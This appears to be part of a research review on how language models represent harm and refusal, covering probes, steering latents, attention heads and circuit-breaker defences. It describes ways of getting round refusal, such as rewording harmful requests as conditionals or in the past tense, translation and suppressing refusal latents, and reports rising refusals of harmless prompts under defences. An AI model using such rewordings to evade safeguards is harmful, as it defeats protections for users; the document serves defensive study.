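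If refusal uses only a narrow harm signal, whether a model "recognises" harm in a reworded request has no single answer. Phrasing the request as a conditional might weaken that signal while leaving the model's wider knowledge of harm intact. The model would then call the request harmful if asked directly, but still answer it. A probe trained on all the available activations might pick up the wider knowledge and miss the weakened signal.

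The same study gives a reason to expect moral knowledge to carry over between grammatical forms better than refusal does, although Reblitz-Richardson did not test this. In OLMo-3, the moral directions had almost reached their final pretraining state (a cosine of 0.999) by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees without rebuilding them. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model (a cosine of 0.155 to its final form). Refusal forms mostly in post-training, where commands dominate, so it is more likely to depend on grammatical form.

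### What a harm probe may be detecting

Probes may detect typical features of harmful prompts instead of harm, and this objection applies to all the evidence from them. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues this from experiments on Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Its classifiers, trained on the last token's activations to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, were at least 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 per cent, so the task hardly required an understanding of harm.

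Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. In effect, a request for instructions on making something dangerous became one for instructions on making bread. A probe that detects harm should label these cleaned requests harmless, but across three models and four sets of requests, the probes did so for only 8 to 37 per cent. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned requests, the probes mostly labelled them correctly. The table shows accuracy on requests from AdvBench, in per cent.

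| Model | Original requests | Cleaned requests | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The cleaned and paraphrased versions are both harmless, so the wording of the requests strongly affected the probes. The probes also responded to individual words, giving false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a computer process. These problems were not limited to one layer or one type of classifier.

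Another result from Wang and colleagues may have a grammatical explanation. They trained probes to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and tested them on AdvBench. The probes classified only 0.4 to 15.2 per cent of AdvBench's harmful requests as harmful. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so something must have systematically biased the probes towards the wrong answer. AdvBench contains only commands, so a probe that had learned to classify questions as harmful and commands as harmless would fail this way. Wang and colleagues did not test grammar separately, but the result illustrates how easily a probe meant to detect harm could detect grammatical mood instead.

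The design of the eight-form study rules out that mistake. Klerings and colleagues trained their probe on harmful and benign commands, so mood could not separate the classes. They also matched the topics of the two classes and used the same model to reword both. General patterns of instruction are therefore unlikely to explain the probe's success. Its accuracy was near 70 per cent instead of 98 or more, as one would expect after removing the easiest shortcuts.

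Even when the topics are matched, however, harmful and harmless requests can use different verbs and nouns, and most of those words remain when the grammar changes. "Prune" and "rose bush" appear in some form in all eight versions of the gardening request. A probe that responded only to words would therefore also have a steady accuracy across the eight forms. The study does not report how well a simple word-counting classifier performs on the same prompts, or how its probe labels cleaned requests, so the 70 per cent could reflect harmful vocabulary as well as harmful intent.

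The objection also applies to Zhao and colleagues' averages, because their harmless examples included ordinary Alpaca instructions. Two of their results are harder to explain by wording alone. Steering along the harm direction changed the model's answer to a direct question about harm. Also, the models wrongly refused some harmless prompts that contained alarming words, but the harm score was correct for 78.5 to 100 per cent of these prompts, depending on the model.

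That second result seems to conflict with the frequent false alarms that Wang and colleagues found on prompts from the same test set. Token position might explain part of the difference. A probe that reads the last token of the whole prompt may detect that the model is about to refuse, and alarming but harmless words can cause a refusal. Zhao and colleagues read harm before the post-instruction tokens. The studies also used different training data and classifiers, so this explanation is tentative.

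Models may understand harm even when probes perform poorly. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5 to 99.8 per cent of the harmful ones and at least 99.8 per cent of the harmless ones. The harmful and harmless sets were easy to tell apart, though, and the test did not compare grammatical forms. Asking about safety also prompts a model to assess harm, which it may do less when it simply answers a request.

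### Translation as a change of form

Translation is a useful comparison because it changes almost every word but keeps the request the same. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examines Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Like many multilingual models, it often answers harmful requests in other languages when it would refuse the same requests in English. The study used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

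One study computed a harm direction separately for each language. At layer 11 of the model's 19 layers (numbered 0 to 18), the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between the English direction and those of the Indian languages, and about 0.95 among the Indian languages. A probe for the prompt's language was right 99.6 per cent of the time at layer 1 but only 40 per cent at layer 11, where guessing would give 17 per cent. The middle of the network therefore represents harm in much the same way in all the languages tested and discards much of the information about the prompt's language.

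This finding weakens Andriushchenko and Flammarion's argument. Refusal did not carry over between tenses, and they inferred from this that the tenses have distinct representations. In Sarvam-30B, refusal also carries over poorly between languages, even though the languages share a harm direction. Evidently a model can refuse inconsistently even with a shared representation, so inconsistent refusal is weak evidence of separate representations.

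The result also helps answer the objection about vocabulary. English and Tamil requests have few tokens in common, so particular trigger words cannot easily explain why their harm directions agree. But a translated command is usually still a command, so translation mainly tests whether a representation of harm survives a change of words. The eight-form study complements this evidence by testing changes of grammar.

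Harm registers more strongly in English than in the Indian languages, even though they share a direction. The harmful and harmless averages were 37.4 apart in English but only 22 to 25 apart in the Indian languages, and a harm probe was about 7 points more accurate in English. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10 at every step of generation, Sarvam-30B refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4 per cent of the harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13 per cent of those harmful requests. These results fit a common mechanism that receives a weaker signal in some languages.

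Languages may differ more in the later layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 128 blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only six of them. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm, and compared the lists for English and the Indian languages. The overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at the last layer, which is about what would be expected by chance. They propose that a shared signal of harm leads to refusal through different experts in different languages.

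Those late differences would be the closest parallel to separate pathways for separate grammatical forms, but the evidence is correlational. If harm has little influence on which experts the last layer uses, the ten highest correlations will be mostly noise, and the lists will differ even if the model handles harm the same way in every language. Disabling the experts on one language's list and measuring refusal in the others would be a better test.

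Languages may also be a special case. Sarvam-30B writes its reasoning mostly in English characters even when the prompt is in an Indian language, so it seems to convert requests into English before it decides how to respond. There is no comparable reason for a model to convert a conditional into a command. The parallel between languages and grammatical forms would be stronger if the harm directions from commands and conditionals had a similarly high cosine and differed mainly in strength. Klerings and colleagues report the accuracy of one probe across the eight forms, but that doesn't establish the angle between those directions or how strongly harm registers along them.

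## What turns recognised harm into a refusal

If a model detects the harm in a reworded request and answers anyway, its refusals presumably depend on something besides harm. Klerings and colleagues looked for that other factor in Gemma-2 2B and found that a latent whose label mentions commands can trigger refusal. This resembles the invented one-detector model, in which a harm signal and an imperative signal add up to a refusal. How close the resemblance is depends on how the researchers found the latent and how strongly they had to activate it.

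### Working back from the refusal signal

The search starts from a number R, the refusal signal, which measures how far the residual stream points along the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt:

R = h · r

Here h is the residual stream vector and r is the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had computed for this model, taken from layer 15 of 26. Klerings and colleagues looked for latents in layers 1 to 5 that raise R, because early layers typically encode grammar. They proceeded as follows:

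1. Collect the harmful conditionals that the model answers. These lie near the boundary between answering and refusing. On a prompt that the model already refuses, R may have levelled off, and its gradient would then say little about what causes refusal.
2. For each of these prompts, compute the gradient of R with respect to the activations at an early layer. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises R fastest.
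3. Score each autoencoder latent by how well its direction dᵢ lines up with that gradient, averaged over the prompts: scoreᵢ = mean of dᵢ · ∇R.
4. Discard every latent that is equally active, on average, on commands and conditionals from a separate collection of ordinary text.
5. In each layer, keep the 50 highest-scoring latents that are more active on commands. Read their labels and pick the ones that seem to concern grammar or phrasing.
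6. Steer with each chosen latent and see whether the model's replies change.

Step 4 filters for grammar only loosely, because it removes a latent only if the difference is exactly zero. The commands also came from television dialogue and Wikipedia deletion debates, while the conditionals came from a different corpus, so some latents may have passed because they respond to writing style rather than grammar. The researchers therefore did most of the selection for grammar in step 5, when they read the labels.

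### Steering the imperative latent

The most effective latent was in layer 5 and had a label about imperative verbs and commands. Klerings and colleagues added its direction at every token of the prompt to induce refusal and subtracted it to suppress refusal. The table gives the results for prompts that the model had originally answered or refused.

| Intervention | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
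| Amplify the imperative latent | 97 harmful requests in the seven other forms, originally answered | 100% refused |
| Amplify a random latent | The same 97 requests | 18% refused, averaged over three latents |
| Amplify the imperative latent | 592 harmless look-alikes in the seven other forms, originally answered | 55% refused |
| Suppress the imperative latent | 100 harmful commands, originally refused | 8% answered harmfully |
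| Suppress the imperative latent | 25 harmless look-alike commands, originally refused | 36% answered |

The 97 harmful requests include only two declaratives, so the result for that form means little. Between 49 and 66 per cent of the look-alikes switched to refusal, depending on the form. The researchers had found the latent using only conditionals, yet it induced refusal in all seven forms.

Suppression also produced harmless answers to 23 per cent of the harmful commands. For instance, when told to write in favour of something terrible, the model no longer refused, but wrote about how terrible it would be.

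The researchers repeated the search in two larger models and got similar results. The search in Qwen2.5 was less complete because autoencoders existed for only four layers.

| Model | Label of the latent | Harmful non-commands switched to refusal | Look-alikes switched to refusal | Harmful commands answered when suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Imperative verbs and commands | 100% | 55.4% | 8.0% |
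| Qwen2.5 7B | "Instructions" | 97.2% | 57.5% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Phrases about getting guidance or instructions | 98.2% | 43.6% | 3.1% |

In all three models, amplifying a latent induces refusal much more reliably than suppressing it removes refusal.

### Grammar or a request for instructions

Klerings and colleagues describe the features they steered as purely syntactic, but the labels do not fully support this. In Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, the labels mention instructions and guidance, which a user can ask for in any grammatical mood. In Gemma-2 2B, eight other latents could also push R across the boundary between answering and refusing. Two of them, labelled as relating to phrases that start with "how to", switched 95.9 and 90.7 per cent of the harmful requests to refusal. Another, labelled as responding to "queries or requests for information and suggestions", switched 78.4 per cent.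 If mood is what matters, a latent for queries should not favour commands over questions.

These latents may all detect someone asking to be told how to do something. In the eight gardening examples, the words "how to" appear only in the command and the declarative, the two forms that Gemma-2 2B refuses most reliably. That may be a coincidence, since many commands in the test set ask for a piece of writing and need not contain the phrase. But it fits the earlier suspicion that the model responds to how plainly a user expresses a wish. The paper's appendix describes the result more cautiously, as sensitivity to the "directive form" of instructions.

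The comparison with random latents cannot show what the imperative latent represents. The search selected latents for raising R, and the researchers discarded any that could not raise or lower it far enough, so the remaining latents were bound to outperform random ones. Latents with equally high scores but no connection to grammar would have been a more informative control. If those also switched nearly every request to refusal, the result would show only that the search finds effective latents. The researchers may also have steered the random latents less strongly, because they scaled each latent relative to its own maximum activation.

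### Is the imperative signal necessary?

Klerings and colleagues suggest that syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported. When they gave 60 everyday requests phrased as commands to Qwen2.5 7B, Apertus 8B and Gemma-2 9B, the models refused at most 1 per cent, so a command must also appear somewhat harmful before these models refuse it.

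The replies of Gemma-2 2B conflict with the first half of the claim, that refusal requires a command. The model refused 603 of 700 harmful requests (86 per cent) in the other seven forms, including 98 of 100 declaratives and 76 of 100 conditionals.

The claim could still hold if the latent is partly active on declaratives and conditionals and refusal requires only this partial activity. The study does not report how active the latent is on each form, but the suppression experiment counts against this idea. If refusal required even partial activity, subtracting the latent should have stopped most refusals of commands, but it stopped only a minority.

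That experiment also casts some doubt on whether R alone determines the reply. The researchers subtracted just enough of the latent to bring the signal for commands below its average for requests that the model answers, but the model still did not answer most commands. Refusal must therefore depend partly on something that R at this layer and token does not capture. The model might recover the decision in later layers, for example, or while it writes its reply.

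### A sum of signals

Klerings and colleagues call the mechanism a soft AND-gate. A strict AND-gate would refuse a request only when it is both harmful and a command, so it would answer every request phrased as a conditional. A soft gate lets one signal make up for weakness in the other, as a plain sum also does.

The invented formula from earlier, in which the model refuses when harm + 0.6 × imperative signal reaches 1.2, reproduces the main results. The table assumes that steering raises the imperative signal to 1.5, which is 50% above its level in a real command.

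| Request | Harm | Command (signal 1) | Conditional (signal 0.2) | Conditional, signal raised to 1.5 | Command, signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmful | 1.3 | 1.90, refused | 1.42, refused | 2.20, refused | 1.30, refused |
| Less obviously harmful | 0.8 | 1.40, refused | 0.92, answered | 1.70, refused | 0.80, answered |
| Harmless but alarming | 0.5 | 1.10, answered | 0.62, answered | 1.40, refused | 0.50, answered |
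| Harmless, slightly alarming | 0.2 | 0.80, answered | 0.32, answered | 1.10, answered | 0.20, answered |
| Everyday | 0 | 0.60, answered | 0.12, answered | 0.90, answered | 0, answered |

The sum explains why the model refuses most conditionals without steering, because the harm in many requests reaches the threshold on its own. It also explains why amplifying the signal affects every harmful request the model had answered but only some of the look-alikes, which start further below the threshold. Removing the signal changes the reply only when harm alone falls short of the threshold.

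The results rule out a strict AND, but they also fit graded rules other than addition. For example, the model could multiply the two signals, so that a request with no harm always scored zero. With strong enough steering, a model that added the signals would refuse even a request for gardening advice, while one that multiplied them never would. The researchers tested the 60 everyday commands without steering, so those results do not distinguish the two rules.

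One pathway is enough to compute a sum, but the steering results do not show that there is only one, because steering would induce refusal in either of the invented models.

### What can drive refusal and what normally does

Steering shows that the latent can drive refusal, and the published counts allow a rough check on whether a real command activates it as strongly. Gemma-2 2B refuses 25 of 100 harmless look-alikes when they are phrased as commands. It normally refuses 15 per cent of them when they are phrased as questions or conditionals, but amplifying the latent raised that to 62 per cent, well above the rate for commands. The amplification therefore gave these requests a stronger signal than a command would normally produce, so the 100 per cent success rate overstates the latent's normal role in refusal.

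Suppressing the imperative latent gives a better estimate of its share of the difference between commands and conditionals. Without steering, the model answers 24 more harmful requests per 100 when they are phrased as conditionals than as commands. Subtracting the latent from commands produced eight harmful answers per 100, a third of that difference. This estimate could be too high, because subtracting a multiple of the latent's maximum activation may remove more than was there, or too low, if other latents compensate. Suppressing several of the other latents found in the search had an equal or larger effect, up to 14 harmful answers per 100, so the imperative latent is probably one of several that carry overlapping information.

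Setting the latent in each conditional to its value in the matching command would directly measure how much of the gap the latent explains. If the model then refused most of the conditionals it had previously answered, the latent would explain most of the gap. The study does not include this test, so its evidence that the latent has a causal influence is much stronger than its evidence for how large that influence normally is.

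### Attention heads that appear when the past tense succeeds

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, looked instead for components that help a past-tense request avoid refusal, so that they would know where to apply a defence. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and OLMo-2 7B.

They reworded each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench 20 times in the past tense and 20 times in the present, and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. This gave them two groups: requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past, and requests that it refused in both. For each group, they compared a clean run with a corrupted one, attaching a reply to every prompt.

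| Group | Clean run | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the past tense | Past-tense request with the model's harmful answer | Present-tense request with a refusal |
| Refused in both tenses | Past-tense request with a refusal | Present-tense request with a refusal |

Every MLP block appeared in the circuits of both groups. In each model, seven to eleven attention heads appeared only in the circuits for requests that the model answered. Park and colleagues call these tense-vulnerable heads. They set the heads' outputs to zero, then measured how many past-tense requests the models still answered and how often the models refused harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for harmful ones.

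| Model | Heads disabled | Past-tense requests answered, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 42% → 29% | 28.9% → 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 51% → 41% | 12.9% → 14.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 9 | 38% → 34% | 70.5% → 73.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 10 | 28% → 22% | 43.5% → 45.1% |

Disabling the chosen heads lowered the success rate by 4 to 13 points, while disabling the same number of random heads lowered it by 1 to 2 points. So at least some of the chosen heads contribute to the past-tense effect. But more than two thirds of the successful requests in every model still succeeded without them, so they do not account for most of the effect. All four models also refused more harmless prompts afterwards, so part of the drop may come from a general increase in refusals. In Gemma-2 9B, the drop in the success rate and the rise in refusals of harmless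 prompts were almost the same size.

The heads may also have less to do with tense than their name suggests. Both groups pair past-tense requests with present-tense ones, so a head that only detects tense should appear in both sets of circuits. The reply changes from a refusal to a harmful answer only in the first group. A head that helps to write harmful answers would therefore appear only in that group's circuits, and disabling it would lower the success rate even if it did not respond to grammar. The two groups also contain different requests, and past-tense questions avoid refusal more often on some topics than on others.

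To check the connection with tense, Park and colleagues trained probes on the heads' outputs. Probes on the best two heads in Llama-3.1 8B distinguished past from present in 73 and 77 per cent of prompts, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Some other heads scored below 50 per cent. The researchers propose that the heads detect tense, and that detecting the past tense makes the later stages treat a request as a question about history. This could be true of the few high-scoring heads. But intervening on only those heads worked less well than intervening on the whole set, so the other heads evidently contribute something besides information about tense.

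Results on other attacks make it less likely that the heads just produce harmful answers. With the same method, the researchers found four heads in Llama-3.1 8B for adversarial suffixes and two for requests translated into formal logic. Only one of these six heads, in the model's first layer, was also among the eleven for the past tense. If the method mainly picked out heads that produce harmful text, the three lists should have overlapped more. The past-tense list also had none of the heads that other work had identified as recalling facts tied to a date, and disabling those heads made almost no difference.

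Short lists of heads can also differ by chance, since circuits vary even between samples of prompts for the same task. The heads that seem specific to successful requests would be stronger evidence if far fewer heads differed between two random halves of the same group, but Park and colleagues do not report this comparison. The shared MLP blocks are weak evidence that the groups use the same pathway. The search kept up to 5,000 edges per circuit, and a circuit that large can easily include every block, so the groups could share all the blocks but connect them differently.

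On balance, the study supports a modest version of the claim that grammatical variants take different internal pathways. A few attention heads seem to matter more when a past-tense request succeeds, while the rest of the circuitry may be largely shared. Successful requests are those the model did not refuse, so the circuits do not show how a model refuses a past-tense request or whether it refuses a command the same way.

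### Many directions that control refusal

Two grammatical forms of a request could take separate early routes to refusal and still share the last steps. A single refusal direction would make this likely, because every route would have to feed into it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that there is more than one refusal direction.

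Refusal directions can also be trained by gradient descent instead of computed by subtracting averages. Adding more of the trained direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. In Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models, removing the trained direction controlled refusal about as well as removing the difference of averages, and lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

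The researchers then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions b₁ to bₙ with weights that are not negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ ≥ 0

The basic directions are at right angles to one another, and every direction in the cone controls refusal. Being at right angles does not guarantee that the directions work through separate mechanisms, because removing one at an early layer can change how strongly the model expresses another at a later layer. The researchers therefore also looked for directions that are unaffected by interventions on the others. They found several and concluded that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

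This conclusion makes separate pathways for separate grammatical forms more plausible, but gradient descent finds any direction with the required effects, including ones the model may hardly use on ordinary prompts. The imperative latent has the same problem. The study also does not match different directions to different wordings.

### Different reasons to refuse

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* comes closer to ordinary behaviour because it derives its directions from natural prompts. In Gemma-2 9B, the directions for its 11 kinds of refusal typically had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Refusals based on safety or content policy clustered separately from refusals of unclear or impossible requests.

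Steering along any of these directions has a similar effect on how often the model refuses, but the direction affects whether it refuses by citing a policy, asking for missing context or deflecting the request.

Removing a direction separates the categories better than adding one. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more broadly. The study decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders and found some latents common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a category or style, which suggests partly separate mechanisms with a common core.

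The autoencoder analysis covers only the token just before the reply, by which point the choice between answering and refusing is largely settled. A shared core at that point doesn't rule out separate routes earlier. The study leaves earlier positions to future work.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked whether two kinds of refusal have separate circuits or two early classifiers that feed a shared final stage. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model's hidden instructions, both of which Gemma-2 9B refuses. For each kind of refusal, they switched off the 250 most closely associated autoencoder latents in the middle of the network.

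| Latents switched off | Harmful requests refused | Questions about hidden instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Those for hidden instructions | 95% | 35% |

Each set of latents mainly affected its own kind of refusal, as expected if the two kinds use different components at this depth. The second result is weaker than it looks because the model mostly switched from refusing outright to deflecting the question, and seldom disclosed more.

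To decide between the two explanations, Khindkar and Povarova repeated the experiment at layers 9 and 31 of the model's 42. At layer 9, the latents for harmful requests had almost no effect, while those for hidden instructions already had some. The researchers take this difference as evidence for separate circuits. But at layer 31, switching off the latents for harmful requests also weakened refusals of hidden instructions. Many of the latents there concern the language of refusal, such as apologies and warnings. A shared final stage would produce this pattern, in which interference appears only near the end. The experiment cannot settle the question because it used 10 to 20 prompts of each kind and tested only three layers.

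Both studies compare reasons for refusing. A harmful command and the matching conditional give a model the same reason to refuse, so they should differ less than a harmful request and a question about hidden instructions. If even the second pair shares the last steps leading to refusal, two grammatical forms of one request probably do too. Otherwise, the question about grammatical forms stays open.

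### The circuits through which steering works

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how adding a refusal direction affects a model's reply. They used EAP-IG, but compared steered and unsteered runs of the same prompt instead of comparing two prompts. They measured the effect at every position in the reply where the two runs favoured different tokens.

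In Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, 8 to 11 per cent of the edges reproduced 85 per cent of the steering effect, and the remaining edges alone reproduced almost none of it. For the first two models, the researchers also trained two more steering directions, one on example replies and one on pairs of better and worse replies. The three directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet a circuit found for one direction worked well for the others, while random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10 per cent of the effect.

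The circuits also shared at least about 90 per cent of their edges, but Cheng and colleagues divide the shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives a higher figure than the edge overlap used elsewhere. Two circuits of equal size that share 90 per cent of their edges by this measure have a Jaccard index of 0.82. If one circuit is four times as large as the other, the index is only 0.22. The successful transfer between circuits is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 90 per cent overlap.

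This result helps explain why the 11 directions for different kinds of refusal had such similar effects. Different directions can feed into the same later mechanism. The result also supports the idea that refusals of commands and conditionals share a final stage, since any signal that reaches this mechanism could act through it.

However, the experiment could not have detected separate early routes. The steered and unsteered runs are identical before the layer where steering begins, so Cheng and colleagues count only edges from that layer onwards. In Gemma-2 2B this is layer 15, the same layer the refusal direction came from in the search for the imperative latent. The circuits therefore exclude anything that might carry grammatical information from layer 5 to layer 15. The researchers also tested only one steering layer per model, so the shared components might differ if steering began at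 another layer.

Their other main finding suggests a further difference between steering and rewording. Refusal steering works mainly by changing the information that attention heads copy from tokens, and depends little on which tokens the heads attend to. When the researchers held every head's attention weights at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.8 per cent of its effect on average. When they held the copied information fixed instead, it lost 64 per cent.

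In the suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues, the suffix shifted the attention of the heads that normally contribute to the refusal direction away from the harmful request. A conditional might have a milder version of this effect, since it reorders the words and adds others for the heads to attend to. If so, a conditional and a command could differ at a step that refusal steering mostly bypasses, even though the later mechanisms are the same for both.

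## What the evidence means for defences that act on internal representations

A representation-level defence acts at particular layers and token positions. Two grammatical forms of a request may differ there even if they share the last steps to a refusal, so the defence could work better on one form than the other. The suggestion that grammatical variants follow separate pathways came from a result in which circuit breakers worked better on one form than another.

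### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to open its reply with a refusal. If an attack gets past that opening, the model can still write the harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, therefore set out to disrupt the internal states that produce the harmful text. Their method, representation rerouting, fine-tunes a model on two sets of examples:

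- The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, written by a language model without safety training.
- The retain set contains ordinary conversations and a collection of prompts about needless refusals.

An unchanged copy of the model serves as the reference. If h(x) is the copy's activation on an example x, and h′(x) is the activation of the model in training, the two loss terms are:

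rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x))), for x in the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖, for x in the retain set

The rerouting loss starts at 1, because the two models are identical, and reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. Later layers then receive a vector that is of little use for continuing the harmful answer, and the model tends to produce incoherent text. The retain loss keeps activations on the other examples where they were. At step t of T, the total loss is:

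loss = α × [(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + (t/2T) × retain loss]

Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both loss terms. The constant α sets the overall scale of the weights. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, and each model took 20 minutes to train on one processor.

The researchers changed Llama-3's training data in two ways because the model already refused well. They added refusals to the retain set so that training would preserve them. They also removed the harmful requests from the circuit breaker examples but kept the harmful answers, since a model that is about to refuse never enters the states they wanted to disrupt.

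The method rests on Zou and colleagues' claim that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". Klerings and colleagues read this as assuming a single direction for harm that doesn't depend on a request's surface form. But the original claim is about the answer rather than the request. A model could represent two forms of a request quite differently and still pass through much the same states while writing the answer. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the rerouting loss covers the text of both the request and the answer, so the trained model may respond to either.

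On HarmBench, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent in Mistral and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent in Llama-3. For requests translated into six languages, the rate fell from 34.1 to 7.3 per cent in Mistral and from 19.3 to 3.5 per cent in Llama-3, so the defence can still work when all the words change. It is less robust to a change of topic. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in the other categories depended largely on how close they were to the training category. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) argue in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original evaluation may have overestimated the defence's robustness. None of the original tests changed only the grammar of a request.

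### Commands and the other seven forms

Klerings and colleagues ran that test on two released models with circuit breakers, one based on Mistral 7B and one on Llama. Harmful commands reliably triggered the scrambling, while the other seven forms mostly led to an ordinary refusal. The models also refused more of the harmless look-alikes than before, which the researchers attribute partly to the difficulty of these prompts. Zou and colleagues had measured over-refusal on everyday conversations, where it rose only from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent in Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent in Llama-3.

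*Mood Matters* is inconsistent about which Llama it tested. The text names Llama-3.1 8B, but the list of models gives the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 8B. The text is probably wrong, because the Hugging Face page for *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR* describes the listed model as a Llama-3 model. This makes little difference to the observation, but it means the undefended Llama-3.1 8B in the main experiment is not a proper baseline for the circuit-breaker model.

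A bigger problem is that Klerings and colleagues do not report how often each form set off the scrambling, drew a refusal or led to a harmful answer. They conclude that circuit breakers do not remove the sensitivity to grammar, but they describe only a difference in which safeguard responds, and an ordinary refusal is also a safe outcome. Establishing whether the defence is weaker against some forms than others would require the rate of harmful answers for each form.

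### Why commands might set off the scrambling

The training was meant to preserve ordinary refusals of harmful questions in a model that refuses well. The result for commands is surprising because undefended models refuse commands more reliably than any other form. If refusal simply acted before the circuit breakers could, commands should have drawn the most ordinary refusals, but they apparently drew the fewest. Refusal acting first may explain the results for the other seven forms, but commands must differ for some other reason.

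The defence probably starts scrambling the model's activations for a command while the model is still reading the prompt. When Zou and colleagues gave their modified Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer, its activations differed sharply from the original model's before it had generated any tokens. If a command has the same effect, the activations are already scrambled by the time the model would normally begin to refuse.

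The training data may explain why commands have this effect. Zou and colleagues describe their harmful requests only as short queries and do not give their grammatical form. If most were commands, the model could have learned to scramble its activations only when it detects both harm and a command. This would parallel the fine-tuning experiment in which safety examples phrased as commands carried over poorly to conditionals. The explanation fits Mistral better than Llama-3, because some of Llama-3's training examples contained no request.

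A weaker signal would give the same pattern. Circuit breakers have no explicit threshold, but training pushes the model to change its activations completely on harmful examples and not at all on harmless ones, so it may change them only partly on requests in between. A harmful request phrased as a conditional could then change the activations too little to produce nonsense and leave the ordinary refusal intact, as happens in the invented one-detector model.

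The model may still process grammatical forms through separate pathways, but no form can bypass the layers where the defence acts, because everything the model computes from a prompt passes through the residual stream at layers 10 and 20. The other forms could avoid the scrambling only if the model represents their harmfulness along different directions, or at different token positions, from the ones that training altered.

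Mistral's refusal rate is a small clue. Without circuit breakers, Mistral answered 57.8 per cent of HarmBench's plain harmful requests, so it refuses far less readily than Llama-3. If it too mostly refused the non-commands after training, training must have added ordinary refusals as well as scrambling. Partly disturbing the activations might produce those refusals, which would favour a graded signal. But Klerings and colleagues do not report the two models' results separately, and the two test sets differ.

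The observation therefore doesn't favour separate pathways over a weaker signal. The explanation from training data is compatible with both, since training on commands could have produced either one.

### Circuit breakers trained on the past tense

Park and colleagues published rates for one grammatical form, the past tense. They trained new circuit breakers on 100 harmful past-tense requests and ordinary conversations, then tested four models on past-tense requests. They compared the results with their own defence, ASGuard, and with representation bending, which fine-tunes a model to push its activations away from those on unsafe examples and towards those on safe ones. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of harmful past-tense requests that the model answered, and the second is the percentage of harmless but alarming prompts that it refused.

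| Model | No defence | Circuit breakers | Representation bending | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42 / 28.9 | 0 / 84.8 | 11 / 77.9 | 8 / 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 / 12.9 | 47 / 13.1 | 30 / 12.2 | 8 / 70.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38 / 70.5 | 36 / 71.1 | 27 / 84.7 | 19 / 88.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 28 / 43.5 | 20 / 43.1 | 23 / 42.8 | 9 / 69.2 |

The training and test requests come from the same 100 items in JailbreakBench, so these rates may overstate how well each defence would work on new requests.

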